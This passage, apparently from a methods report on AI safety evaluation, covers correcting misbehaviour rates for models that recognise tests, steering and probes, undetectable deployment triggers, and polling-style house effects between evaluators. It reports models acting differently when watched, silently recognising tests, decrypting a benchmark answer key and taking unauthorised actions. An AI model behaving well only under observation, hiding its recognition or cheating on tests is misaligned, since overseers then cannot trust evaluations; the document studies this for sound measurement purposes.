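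The deployment share has to come from interactions like those in the test. Anthropic's comparison used ordinary coding sessions, and Anthropic warns that models might wrongly suspect a test more often in real high-stakes situations. In a passage about Claude Opus 4.6 quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Anthropic also raised the possibility that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse. If so, the suspicion would protect real users too. If the model suspected a test in half of real misuse attempts, the adjusted rate for those attempts would be 4.0%, not 5.8%. Mowshowitz remarks that this explanation should not be hard to test, and a developer could start by measuring how often the model suspects a test during real misuse attempts.

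Even a correct adjustment applies only to interactions like those in the test. If such interactions make up 1% of traffic and the model never misbehaves in the rest, its misbehaviour rate across all traffic is 0.058%.

### When recognition makes behaviour worse

The adjustment can also lower the estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes runs in which the model's internal activity suggested it thought it was in a fake environment that tested whether it would refuse, yet it complied. In other runs, it seemed to think someone had deliberately given it the chance to take an unauthorised action, and it took that action. In still others, it recognised a test without saying so and behaved well. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common each pattern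 is.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 6% of recognised runs and 2% of unrecognised ones, the reverse of the first example. The raw rate is 5.2% and the adjusted rate is 2.2%.

Some misbehaviour is possible only in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a report by Coleman (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 web-search problems. In two cases the model failed to find the answer, worked out which benchmark it was in and decrypted the answer key. It made 16 further attempts. Ordinary search requests have no answer key, so this way of cheating should count for little in an estimate of how the model handles them, although the willingness to cheat may still matter.

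### Running the same scenarios with less recognition

An experiment can avoid comparing unlike scenarios by changing whether the model recognises the test, most simply by editing the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to act against its employer, removing "metacognitive instructions" from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. But these instructions to reflect may influence behaviour directly, so removing them could change the misbehaviour rate for reasons unrelated to whether the model recognises the test.

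Developers can also adjust the model's internal activations, a method called activation steering. In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic used contrasting pairs of prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with test awareness. It found two more directions using prompts about being monitored and about behaving differently when unobserved. It then ran its behavioural tests while pushing the activations away from each direction, about as hard as it could without producing many garbled or odd outputs.

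Pushing activations in any direction might disrupt a model, so Anthropic repeated the tests with control vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. An evaluator would subtract the effect of these controls.

Suppose steering lowers recognition from 80% to 30% of runs and raises misbehaviour from 2.8% to 5.0%, while control vectors raise misbehaviour to 3.2% and leave recognition unchanged. Reducing recognition by 50 points then raises misbehaviour by 1.8 points, the difference between 5.0% and 3.2%. Matching deployment requires a reduction of 75 points, so if the relationship is linear, misbehaviour rises by 2.7 points and the adjusted rate is 5.5%. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, and it is valid only if steering affects misbehaviour solely by changing recognition.

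Hua and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a model trained to write code differently under evaluation. Its behaviour on deployment-like prompts gave them a known right answer against which to check the result. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, steering made the model's behaviour under evaluation more like its deployment behaviour, even when the prompt still contained an evaluation cue. This shows that steering can work on a behaviour that researchers trained into a model, which may be easier to undo than one that developed during ordinary training.

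For real models, the true deployment behaviour is unknown. Anthropic found that steering an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less. Even so, the steered model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Helping users with harmful requests increased most. Following harmful system prompts and deceiving users increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Steering had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. The pattern was much the same for Opus 4.6.

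### Steering can weaken refusal directly

One would also expect harmful compliance to increase if steering simply made the model less able to refuse. The control vectors wouldn't reveal this, because a vector about trains has no particular connection to refusal.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* tested for this overlap in QwQ-32B, using individual neurons instead of a single vector. The researchers identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in the model's reasoning that mentioned a test and those that didn't. They then fixed each neuron's activity at its average over the sentences that didn't mention a test. Across several models and benchmarks, the share of runs with remarks about testing fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%.

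QwQ-32B also refused less, even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. When the researchers repeated the intervention but left the part of the signal tied to refusal untouched, about half of the lost refusals returned while the remarks stayed rare. If the same held in the steering example above, about half of the 2.7-point increase would be a side effect, and the adjusted rate would be about 4.2% instead of 5.5%. The signal's overlap with refusal could be larger or smaller in other models.

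*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found a similar problem in Kimi K2.5. It tested four steering methods from Anthropic's system cards, and only the one that contrasts fiction with reality worked on that model. This method changed test awareness and harmfulness together, so the evaluator couldn't tell which had changed the behaviour.

Steering awareness in both directions is a useful check. If awareness restrains a model, adding it should reduce harm and removing it should increase harm. A new vector in the same study could raise or lower Kimi K2.5's awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength, so awareness alone can't explain the result.

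### Recognition that remains after the remarks are gone

Steering may also stop a model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them. Anthropic found that steering Opus 4.6 reduced its spoken awareness of being tested much more than its unspoken awareness. If the model stopped mentioning tests, an evaluator who relied on its remarks would conclude that it no longer recognised them and make no further correction.

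Montoya and colleagues trained two models to write code differently in tests. After the remarks had gone, the test and deployment rates still differed by 7.0 percentage points for Nemotron and 65.3 points for Qwen. Treating Qwen's test runs as deployment would therefore misstate its deployment rate by that larger amount.

Probes could still detect the difference. Montoya and colleagues trained theirs only on examples unrelated to coding, then applied them to the coding responses that no longer contained the remarks. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for the Nemotron model and 0.71 for the Qwen model. A probe is therefore a better check than the model's remarks, but it would still misclassify many runs.

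The intervention in the QwQ-32B study, which held 30,000 neurons at their average levels, lowered a probe's score for awareness by 1.98, even before the model had written anything. Doing the same to 30,000 random neurons lowered the score by 1.07, so over half of the apparent reduction came from disturbing that many neurons, regardless of which ones. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* warns that every available solution risks making awareness less visible instead of less common.

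### A trigger that tests rarely contain

A model might behave well in nearly every test because the conditions that trigger its misbehaviour rarely occur there. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an evaluator who sees only outputs can be about such a model. For example, a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather may fail in snow, which an owner in a snowy region will meet on almost every trip. For a model that recognises tests, the trigger is whatever leads it to classify a situation as real.

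Suppose one model never misbehaves, and a second is identical except that it always misbehaves when the trigger is present. The trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test prompts but in 10% of real interactions, so the second model misbehaves 10% of the time in deployment. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger. If it never appears, the two models' outputs look the same, and no analysis of them can show whether the rate of misbehaviour in deployment is 0% or 10%.

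Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the evaluator's average error must be at least:

minimum error = (δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Here ε is the trigger's share of test prompts, δ is its share of deployment, L is how much it raises the misbehaviour rate, and m is the number of tests. In the example, the lower bound on the error is (0.10 × 1 / 4) × 0.905, or 2.3 percentage points. The true minimum is higher, because even an evaluator who knew that these were the only two possibilities would be wrong by about 4.5 points on average. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

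The theorem assumes that the two models behave identically whenever the trigger is absent and that the evaluator draws prompts at random from the test distribution. It concerns the worst case, and Srivastava says it does not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Many would probably show some sign of the problem on other prompts.

Evaluators who search for failures may also do better than random testing. Srivastava gives a lower limit for them too, but in the example it is about a thousandth as large. The proof scatters triggers at random over all possible prompts, which makes them as rare in deployment as in testing. Srivastava then uses cryptography to show that a trigger can be common in deployment and still impossible to find by searching. In this construction, real inputs carry a code that the model can check but the evaluator cannot produce. The result depends on standard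 but unproven assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator can generate valid codes.

### Estimating the rate with a probe

Access to the model's activations offers a way around the limit. Srivastava proposes using a probe to estimate how often the trigger is present in deployment, then combining that share with the misbehaviour rates when the trigger is present and when it is absent. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects for probe errors, as it does for grader errors.

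In the example at the start of this section, the trigger is present when the model takes a situation as real, which happens in 20% of tests and 95% of deployment. Suppose a probe detects this with a sensitivity (Se) of 0.9 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.8, so Youden's J is 0.7. It flags 86.5% of deployment interactions, and the formula recovers the true share:

share taken as real = (0.865 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 95%

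The misbehaviour rates need correcting too, because each group contains runs that belong in the other. Let F be the share of all test runs that the probe flags and in which the model misbehaves, and U the share in which it misbehaves but the probe doesn't flag it. Both are 1.4% here. Then:

rate when taken as real = [Sp × F − (1 − Sp) × U] / (J × share of tests taken as real) = 6%

rate when recognised = [Se × U − (1 − Se) × F] / (J × share of tests recognised) = 2%

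Combining these with the deployment shares gives 5.8% again. An evaluator who used the probe's labels uncorrected would get 3.8%. The formula as Srivastava prints it omits the group sizes and would give 4.0%.

Srivastava's stated cost, for a margin of error e and a probability η of missing it, is:

samples needed = 18 / (J² × e²) × ln(12/η)

With this probe, a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence would require about 2 million test runs and 2 million deployment interactions. A five-point margin lowers both figures to about 80,000. The formula uses very cautious inequalities. If the evaluator already knows the probe's error rates, an ordinary variance calculation suggests that about 17,000 test runs would be enough for the one-point margin in this example.

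But the stated number of test runs is too low when the model takes few tests as real, because the missing group sizes affect that number too. If the model took only 1% of tests as real, the ordinary calculation would require about 2.5 million runs, more than the 2 million said to be enough. The requirement grows as the share falls, so even with the probe, evaluators still need some tests that the model takes as real.

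The probe must also have the same error rates in tests and deployment, and most outside evaluators can't run it on deployment traffic. A developer who can grade a random sample of real interactions can estimate the overall rate of bad responses from that sample without the probe. The method is more useful when the developer can record activations but can't have anyone read the conversations.

### What to report

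An evaluator should publish the raw rate, the adjusted rate and the range of rates that plausible assumptions produce. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, follows a similar rule for grader errors. It treats the unadjusted violation rate as a primary result and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the result depends on the assumptions. This approach suits adjustments for test recognition even better, because an evaluator can usually measure a grader's mistakes more reliably than whether a model suspected a test.

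The report might include this table for the example at the start of this section. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Estimated deployment rate |
|---|---|
| The model would have misbehaved in 1% of the recognised scenarios if it had taken them as real | 2.1% |
| Recognition makes no difference (raw rate) | 2.8% |
| Half of similar real interactions also arouse suspicion | 4.0% |
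| Simple adjustment | 5.8% |
| The model would have misbehaved in 10% of the recognised scenarios if it had taken them as real | 8.8% |
| The model silently recognised half of the tests counted as unrecognised | 9.6% |

The first row belongs in the table only if some evidence suggests that recognition makes this model behave worse, such as runs where it treats the scenario as a game. The range of 2.1% to 9.6% doesn't include sampling error, which adds about three points either way to the simple adjustment alone. The range also doesn't account for a trigger that never appeared in the tests.

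If the safety limit is 5%, the model passes on the raw rate and fails on the adjusted one. More runs of the same scenarios would narrow the margins of error, but the two rates would still fall on opposite sides of the limit. The evaluator would learn more from new scenarios that the model takes as real, or from measuring how often it suspects a test in similar real interactions. Evaluators should also choose the adjustment and the range before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick assumptions that make the model pass or fail as they prefer.

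## Estimating consistent differences between evaluators

Evaluators who use different prompts, graders or adjustments often publish different rates for the same model. Survey researchers have the same problem with polling organisations, which they call houses. A house effect is the consistent difference between one organisation's results and those of others measuring the same thing. An analyst can estimate this difference and remove it from a comparison without knowing which organisation is right.

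### How survey researchers found house effects

*In Search of House Effects* (Smith, 1978) examined whether researchers could study trends in public opinion by combining surveys from different organisations. Smith found 33 cases in which two US organisations had asked the same question within five months of each other. The results differed significantly in 10 of them.

Several of these differences had other causes. Support for environmental spending was 13 points lower in a December 1973 survey by Roper than in the General Social Survey three months later, but the oil embargo was dominating the news in December. When people recalled their 1968 vote, the survey that named Nixon before Humphrey recorded five to seven points more support for Nixon. The clearest house effect was that Roper's surveys had a higher share of "don't know" answers on all ten spending questions. A similar effect could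 arise in AI evaluations if one evaluator counts ambiguous responses as safe and another discards them.

Smith concluded that house effects were real but not a large, general problem. Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, found much bigger ones in 66 polls by five organisations before the 2004 Australian election. Differences between organisations accounted for 41% of the variation in the governing Coalition's measured support, while a time trend on its own explained about 1%. Jackman's model for combining the polls is:

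poll result = true support that day + house effect + sampling error

True support on each day equals the previous day's support plus a small random change, and each organisation's house effect stays constant throughout the campaign. The version for AI evaluations is simpler, because a fixed version of a model doesn't change from day to day:

measured rate = model's true rate + evaluator's house effect + sampling error

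### Linking two evaluators through a shared model

Suppose evaluator A measures a misbehaviour rate of 10% for model X and 14% for model Y, while evaluator B measures 20% for Y and 22% for model Z. B's rate for Y, the model they both tested, is 6 points higher than A's. Subtracting 6 points from B's rate for Z gives 16% on A's scale. Z's rate is then 6 points higher than X's, compared with 12 points higher in the published rates.

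Comparing X and Z through Y adds sampling error. If each rate comes from 1,000 independent runs, the 6-point gap between X and Z has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points. The margin would be 2.9 points if A had tested both models.

Developers often compare scores from different sources without any such adjustment. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight had rerun the comparison models under one setup.

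Placing Z at 16% on A's scale doesn't mean that 16% is correct. The four results also fit if both house effects are 5 points higher and every model's true rate is 5 points lower:

| Assumption | House effect of A | House effect of B | True rate of X | True rate of Y | True rate of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is unbiased | 0 | +6 | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Both effects are 5 points higher | +5 | +11 | 5% | 9% | 11% |
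| The effects sum to zero | −3 | +3 | 13% | 17% | 19% |

In every row, an evaluator's house effect plus a model's true rate equals the rate that the evaluator published. More runs cannot show which row is right, because the data determine only the differences between evaluators and between models, not the overall level. If the safety limit is 12%, Z passes in the second row and fails in the other two.

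### Fixing the overall level

The analyst needs another piece of information or an assumption to choose among these solutions. *Where to locate the Bayesian analysis* (2015), a post by an Australian poll analyst, lists three options: match the estimates to an election result, treat one or more trusted pollsters as correct, or assume that the house effects sum to zero. For polls around the 2013 Australian election, the first and last options gave curves with almost identical trends, about half a point apart in level.

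The level can be much further off. Jackman measured the five house effects against the 2004 election result, in which the Coalition won 52.7% of the vote after minor-party preferences. They were −5.7, −4.9, −2.9, −1.1 and +0.1 points, averaging −2.8. If Jackman had assumed that they summed to zero, the final estimate would have been about 49.9%, putting the winning side narrowly behind. Trusting only Galaxy (+0.1) would have worked well, but trusting only Newspoll (−2.9) would have been no better than assuming that the effects summed to zero.

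Pollsters can check their estimates against election results, but AI evaluators have few equivalents. Knowing model Y's deployment rate would be enough to determine the other values in the table, provided the house effects are the same for every model. If Y's true rate were 9%, for example, the second row would be correct. Without a known rate, the safest option is to name a reference evaluator, such as A, and report every rate "on A's scale", without claiming that A is right.

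The zero-sum assumption is riskier, because evaluators can share a bias. If models behave better whenever they recognise a test, every evaluator's rates may be too low, and forcing the house effects to sum to zero hides this shared error. The estimates also depend on which evaluators take part. If an evaluator C joins with rates 12 points above A's, the house effects become −6, 0 and +6, and the estimated rate of every model rises by 3 points although no model has changed.

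### Designing tests that overlap

Evaluators can only be compared if shared models connect them. If evaluators A and B have no model in common but each shares one with C, the analyst can link them through C, though this adds sampling error. If two evaluators have no direct or indirect link, a difference between their results could come from the models, the evaluators or both.

The same applies to people who label responses. In 2025 an international network of government institutes tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that participants analysed the results for their respective languages. A high failure rate in one language could therefore mean that the agents were less safe in it or that its annotators were stricter. Having annotators from several institutes label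 the same English transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

Evaluators should also run some identical tests. If A and B grade the same 500 transcripts, any consistent difference comes from their graders. If they run the same prompts through their own software and one grader labels all the responses, any consistent difference comes from the software or settings. Smith recommended copying interviewer instructions, question order and the rules for coding answers, as well as the wording of questions. For AI tests, evaluators should also copy the exact version of the code. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, treats a benchmark's documentation and its released code as separate sources because the two can differ.

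Repeated runs show how much of a difference between evaluators is due to chance. In the network's hacking tests, the uncertainty in success rates fell over the first five attempts at each task, but not much over the next five. On roughly half the tasks in one of the two benchmarks, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. With only one attempt per task, two identical evaluators could easily look different.

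With little overlap, a large estimated house effect may be mostly chance. Poll analysts therefore shrink estimates based on few polls towards zero, as *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* describes. How much they shrink them depends on how large they expect house effects to be. *Estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020) assumed that house effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each rate came from 1,000 runs, the same assumption would shrink the 6-point difference between A and B to about 3.7 points. But 1.5 points is probably too small for AI evaluators, whose scores on the same benchmark can differ by more than 20 points.

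House effects can also change over time. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) lets one pollster's house effect change from the date the pollster added an online sample. An AI evaluator who replaces a grader should likewise estimate a new house effect, by regrading stored transcripts or retesting some old models.

### When the difference depends on the model

Subtracting 6 points from B's rate for Z assumes that B is 6 points higher than A on every model. Suppose B uses a grader that favours the style of Z's developer and is 4 points more lenient towards Z than towards other models. B's house effect on Z is then 2 points instead of 6, and A would have measured 20% for Z, not 16%. Y comes from another developer, so comparing A's and B's results on Y can't reveal this. The models that both evaluators test should include at least one from each developer in the comparison.

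The three-model example has no spare data to check the assumption that the difference between evaluators is constant. If B also tests X and measures 16%, the gap is 6 points for both X and Y, which fits the assumption. If B measures 11%, the gap is 1 point for X and 6 for Y. With 1,000 runs per rate, the margin of error on that 5-point discrepancy is about 4.2 points, so smaller discrepancies would be hard to detect.

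With more shared models, the analyst can estimate how reliable the link is. Suppose the gaps on three shared models are 5, 6 and 7 points. The average is 6, and the analyst can predict that A would measure 16% for Z, give or take about 5 points. If the gaps are −2, 6 and 14, the average is still 6, but the margin grows to about 40 points, which makes the prediction useless. In that case, A should test Z directly.

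Subtracting a constant number of percentage points can also give impossible results for rare behaviour. If B measures 2% for a fourth model, subtracting 6 points gives −4%. An alternative is to assume that B's odds of a bad result are the same multiple of A's for every model. For Y, B's odds are 0.25 and A's are 0.163, a ratio of 1.54. Dividing B's odds by this ratio turns its 2% into 1.3% and its 22% for Z into 15.5%. Testing which assumption fits better requires results from both evaluators on some models with low rates and some with high rates.

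*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) describes a test of whether six models avoid sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The test compared asking the models directly with using a scaffold that split each task into parts and combined the results. The scaffold changed the average score by little more than 2 points, but Claude Opus's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. An evaluator who always used this scaffold would have almost no house effect on average, yet would find a 2-point gap between two models that were 38 points apart when asked directly.

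The researcher also built the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, which was one of the six models tested and received the highest safety scores. The post acknowledges that small decisions during development could have favoured Opus-like answers. Its main conclusions held when Opus was left out, but this doesn't show that Opus's own score is fair. Repeating the test with software built using another model would be a better check.

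*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how test settings affect the ranking of three small open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families. It used five benchmarks and varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, for a total of 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings appeared. Leaving out the most random output setting reduced this to five.

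On the four benchmarks where the researchers could break down the variance in scores, the settings alone accounted for 19% to 35% of it and the choice of model for 2% to 25%. Interactions, such as a prompt that helps one model and hurts another, accounted for 41% to 54%. If evaluators differ in settings like these, estimating one house effect per evaluator will miss much of the disagreement.

The models in the grid were small and ran at reduced numerical precision, so the result may not carry over to leading models. In a smaller check with four combinations of settings, scores for versions of Qwen and Yi with 32 and 34 billion parameters varied by less than 7 points on three benchmarks but by 28 to 63 points on the other two, so using larger models doesn't reliably remove the variation.

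### Why scores on the same benchmark differ

Separately from the grid, Li and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with the same stated configuration of 300 questions, no worked examples and no randomness in the output. Two of the benchmarks were available in more than one package: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

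| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| BBQ | not available | 91.0% | 68.3% |

Inspect's score is 6 points above HELM's on TruthfulQA and almost 23 points below it on BBQ. With 300 questions, the 6-point gap could be chance, but the BBQ gap is far too large to be. An analyst who estimated Inspect's house effect on TruthfulQA and applied it to BBQ would make the comparison worse.

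The evaluation packages measure different things under the same benchmark name. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers, Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, and HELM uses a third method. Each package also sampled its own questions. Li and colleagues therefore don't attribute the score gaps to any single cause, and conclude that publishing a configuration isn't enough for someone else to reproduce the score.

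Simple benchmarks can be more consistent across evaluators. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, compared four implementations of the science test GPQA-Diamond, which used different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. Developers' published scores still matched those from independent runs. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on a test of 198 questions.

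Tests of agents leave more room for evaluators to differ. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, changing the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some customer-service tests, such as Tau2-Bench, use a second model to play the customer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, notes that evaluators on Tau2-Bench use different models as the customer, and that this choice alone can move a score by up to 23.7 points.

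The company hosting an open model can affect the score too. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers and that one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. These problems were worse for newer models, and hosts tend to fix them over time. A difference between two evaluators' scores in the week of a release may disappear a month later, so the analyst should record the host and date of each test.

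Bugs in an evaluator's code can also cause house effects. Li and colleagues corrected several bugs in their software before publishing, and one score moved by 51 points. In the scaffolding study, a faulty rule for extracting answers created a false 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal until the researcher read the responses alongside them.

### House effect or different target quantity

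Results on one topic can also differ because of timing, definitions or target populations. *The Importance of House Effects for Repeated Public Opinion Surveys* distinguishes all three from house effects, which are differences between measurements of the same quantity. If two results measure different quantities, subtracting the gap between them would turn a correct estimate of one quantity into a guess at the other.

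*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a 2024 joint exercise in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore first measured 89.9%, more than 5 points below the highest score. The institutes then shared their code and logs and found that they had extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK.

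Finding the cause was much better than estimating a house effect, because adding 6 points to all of Singapore's scores would have given wrong results wherever the model's answers were short and easy to extract.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK measured 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7 out of 100. The institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The UK and Singapore gave basic instructions, while the US refined its prompts and had the model reason before answering. The US score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the UK score is closer to what it does with little help. A safety evaluator might want the first to estimate the worst case, or the second to estimate ordinary use.

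Question format can also change what an evaluation measures. In the scaffolding study, five models gave unbiased answers to 83.0% of BBQ questions when they were multiple-choice and 99.2% when the same questions were open-ended. More lenient scoring of open answers doesn't seem to explain this, because scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by 9.2 points on switching to open-ended questions. People rarely give a chatbot lettered options, so the open-ended rate is probably closer to behaviour in deployment.

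*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic check that flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric when they come from different organisations and differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. The check separately flags differences between one organisation's own setups, which helps show whether settings alone could explain the gap. However, a fixed threshold is too crude for safety rates. It would miss a disagreement between 1% and 4%, even though one evaluator finds four times as much misbehaviour as the other. On a test as small as GPQA-Diamond, chance alone could often produce a difference above the threshold.

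When evaluators disagree, they should first check whether they are trying to estimate the same quantity. If they aren't, readers need both rates, with their definitions. If they are, the evaluators can exchange transcripts and code to look for the cause, and estimate a house effect only for the part of the difference they can't explain. Estimating a house effect doesn't determine how much weight each evaluator's adjusted rate deserves.

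## Weighting evaluators that disagree

Suppose three evaluators have tested the same version of a model for the same behaviour and removed every difference they can explain. Evaluator A finds misbehaviour in 2% of 10,000 runs, B in 5% of 1,000 and C in 6% of 500. Combining these results into a single estimate requires deciding how much each should count, and common weighting rules give estimates from 2.2% to 4.3%.

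### Weighting rules and their assumptions

Equal weights give 4.3%. They suit evaluators who are about equally accurate, even if some made more runs than others. The result is misleading when one evaluator is much less careful than the rest, or when two use the same prompts and grader, which counts nearly the same measurement twice.

Weighting by sample size gives 2.4%, the same as pooling all 11,500 runs. This weighting is right only if all the error is due to chance. A supplied 87% of the runs, so 87% of any bias from A's prompts or grader carries into the estimate. The same rule would have given the huge Facebook vaccine survey far more weight than the smaller but far more accurate Ipsos poll.

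Inverse-variance weighting gives each result a weight of one over its variance. If the results are unbiased and independent, no other weighted average is more precise. Counting only the sampling variance gives 2.2% here. It also gives more weight to evaluators who find less misbehaviour, because the estimated variance of a rate, p(1 − p)/n, shrinks as the rate approaches zero. Two evaluators with 1,000 runs each and rates of 2% and 6% would average 3.0% instead of 4%. Using their pooled rate to calculate both variances removes this bias.

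The rates of A, B and C differ by far more than chance would explain, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The analyst can include this disagreement in the variance:

weight = 1 / (sampling variance + variance between evaluators)

The estimate is then 4.2%, close to the result with equal weights. A has ten times as many runs as B but gets only 11% more weight, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences in method.

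An aggregator can also give more weight to evaluators that have been accurate before. This assumes that past errors predict future ones and that there are enough known answers to measure those past errors. With three past elections or deployment rates to check against, an evaluator's true typical error could be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one, so a lucky evaluator can easily outrank a good one. A track record also goes out of date when the evaluator changes its grader or when new models recognise tests that earlier models did not.

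### Inferring reliability from agreement

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for combining doctors' conflicting assessments of the same patients without knowing the right answers. Applied to AI responses, the method starts from the majority label for each response and estimates each rater's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) as if those labels were correct. It then recalculates the odds that each response is bad, multiplying them by Se/(1 − Sp) for every rater who flagged it and by (1 − Se)/Sp for every rater who passed it. It repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing. A flag from a rater with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 multiplies the odds by 45, compared with 3 for a rater with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8.

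The Dawid-Skene method assumes that evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are bad and 40 of those are politely worded. Four evaluators use graders from one model family, which pass all 40, while a fifth evaluator flags them. None of the five makes any other mistake, so four report that 6% of responses are bad and the fifth correctly reports 10%. Dawid-Skene estimates 6%, because it rates the four as perfect and treats the fifth's 40 correct flags as false alarms. A plain average of the five rates, 6.8%, would be closer to the true rate. People could find out which evaluators are right by labelling a few dozen of the disputed responses.

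Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses a related method in a test of office work. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how AI judges compare pairs of submissions. A statistical model called Crowd-BT then estimates the quality of the submissions, accounting for each judge's reliability, which it estimates from past judgments. The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which reduces favouritism towards any one model family.

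### The error that polls share

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of the error in election polls is shared across polls. The study compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level US elections between 1998 and 2014. It used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when voters' changes of mind should matter least. The polls typically missed the result by about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins imply.

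| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Elections | 241 | 188 | 179 |
| Typical error (points) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Error expected from sampling alone (points) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 95% intervals that contained the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average size of the shared bias (points) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Across all the elections, the polls did not favour either party on average, but polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction. Extra noise couldn't explain the misses, because when the researchers simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual sampling variance, the average poll for each election still landed closer to the result than the real averages did.

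To separate the shared error from the rest, they modelled each poll as a draw from a normal distribution:

mean of the distribution = p, where log-odds of p = log-odds of the election result + α + β × days before the election

variance of the distribution = p(1 − p)/n + τ²

Here n is the number of respondents, and α and β describe the bias common to all polls of one election, which can change as election day approaches. τ² is the variance between polls beyond random sampling, including house effects, which have no separate term. Each election has its own α, β and τ², but in the model these come from common distributions, so the estimates for an election with only two polls also draw on data from other elections. The estimated shared bias was about 2 points on real polls, compared with only 0.2 points on simulated polls with no bias.

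Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters miss the same hard-to-reach people, predict turnout with similar rules and correct for nonresponse in similar ways. When polls overstated a party's support in a state's Senate race, they also tended to overstate it in the races for governor and president, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the errors. In 2016, forecasters who underestimated such correlations were far too confident that Hillary Clinton would win.

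Pollsters can also make their results look more alike by "herding", or adjusting them to match earlier polls. In an earlier draft of their paper, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls of the same election had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, compared with the 2 points expected from sampling alone. Any herding therefore narrowed the spread by less than real differences between pollsters widened it. AI evaluators could herd too, for example by debugging their code only until it reproduces a published score.

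"Twice the stated margin" summarizes only these polls. A poll of 800 people has a stated margin of 3.5 points, and one of 80,000 has a margin of 0.35. Doubling the second gives 0.7, well below the shared bias of 2. In a discussion on the *Survey Statistics* post, Gelman agreed that treating the factor of two as a general principle is problematic. Another commenter there reported a trend towards smaller but more uniform errors in 6,375 polls of Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, and averaging helps less when errors are more uniform.

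### Working backwards from the result

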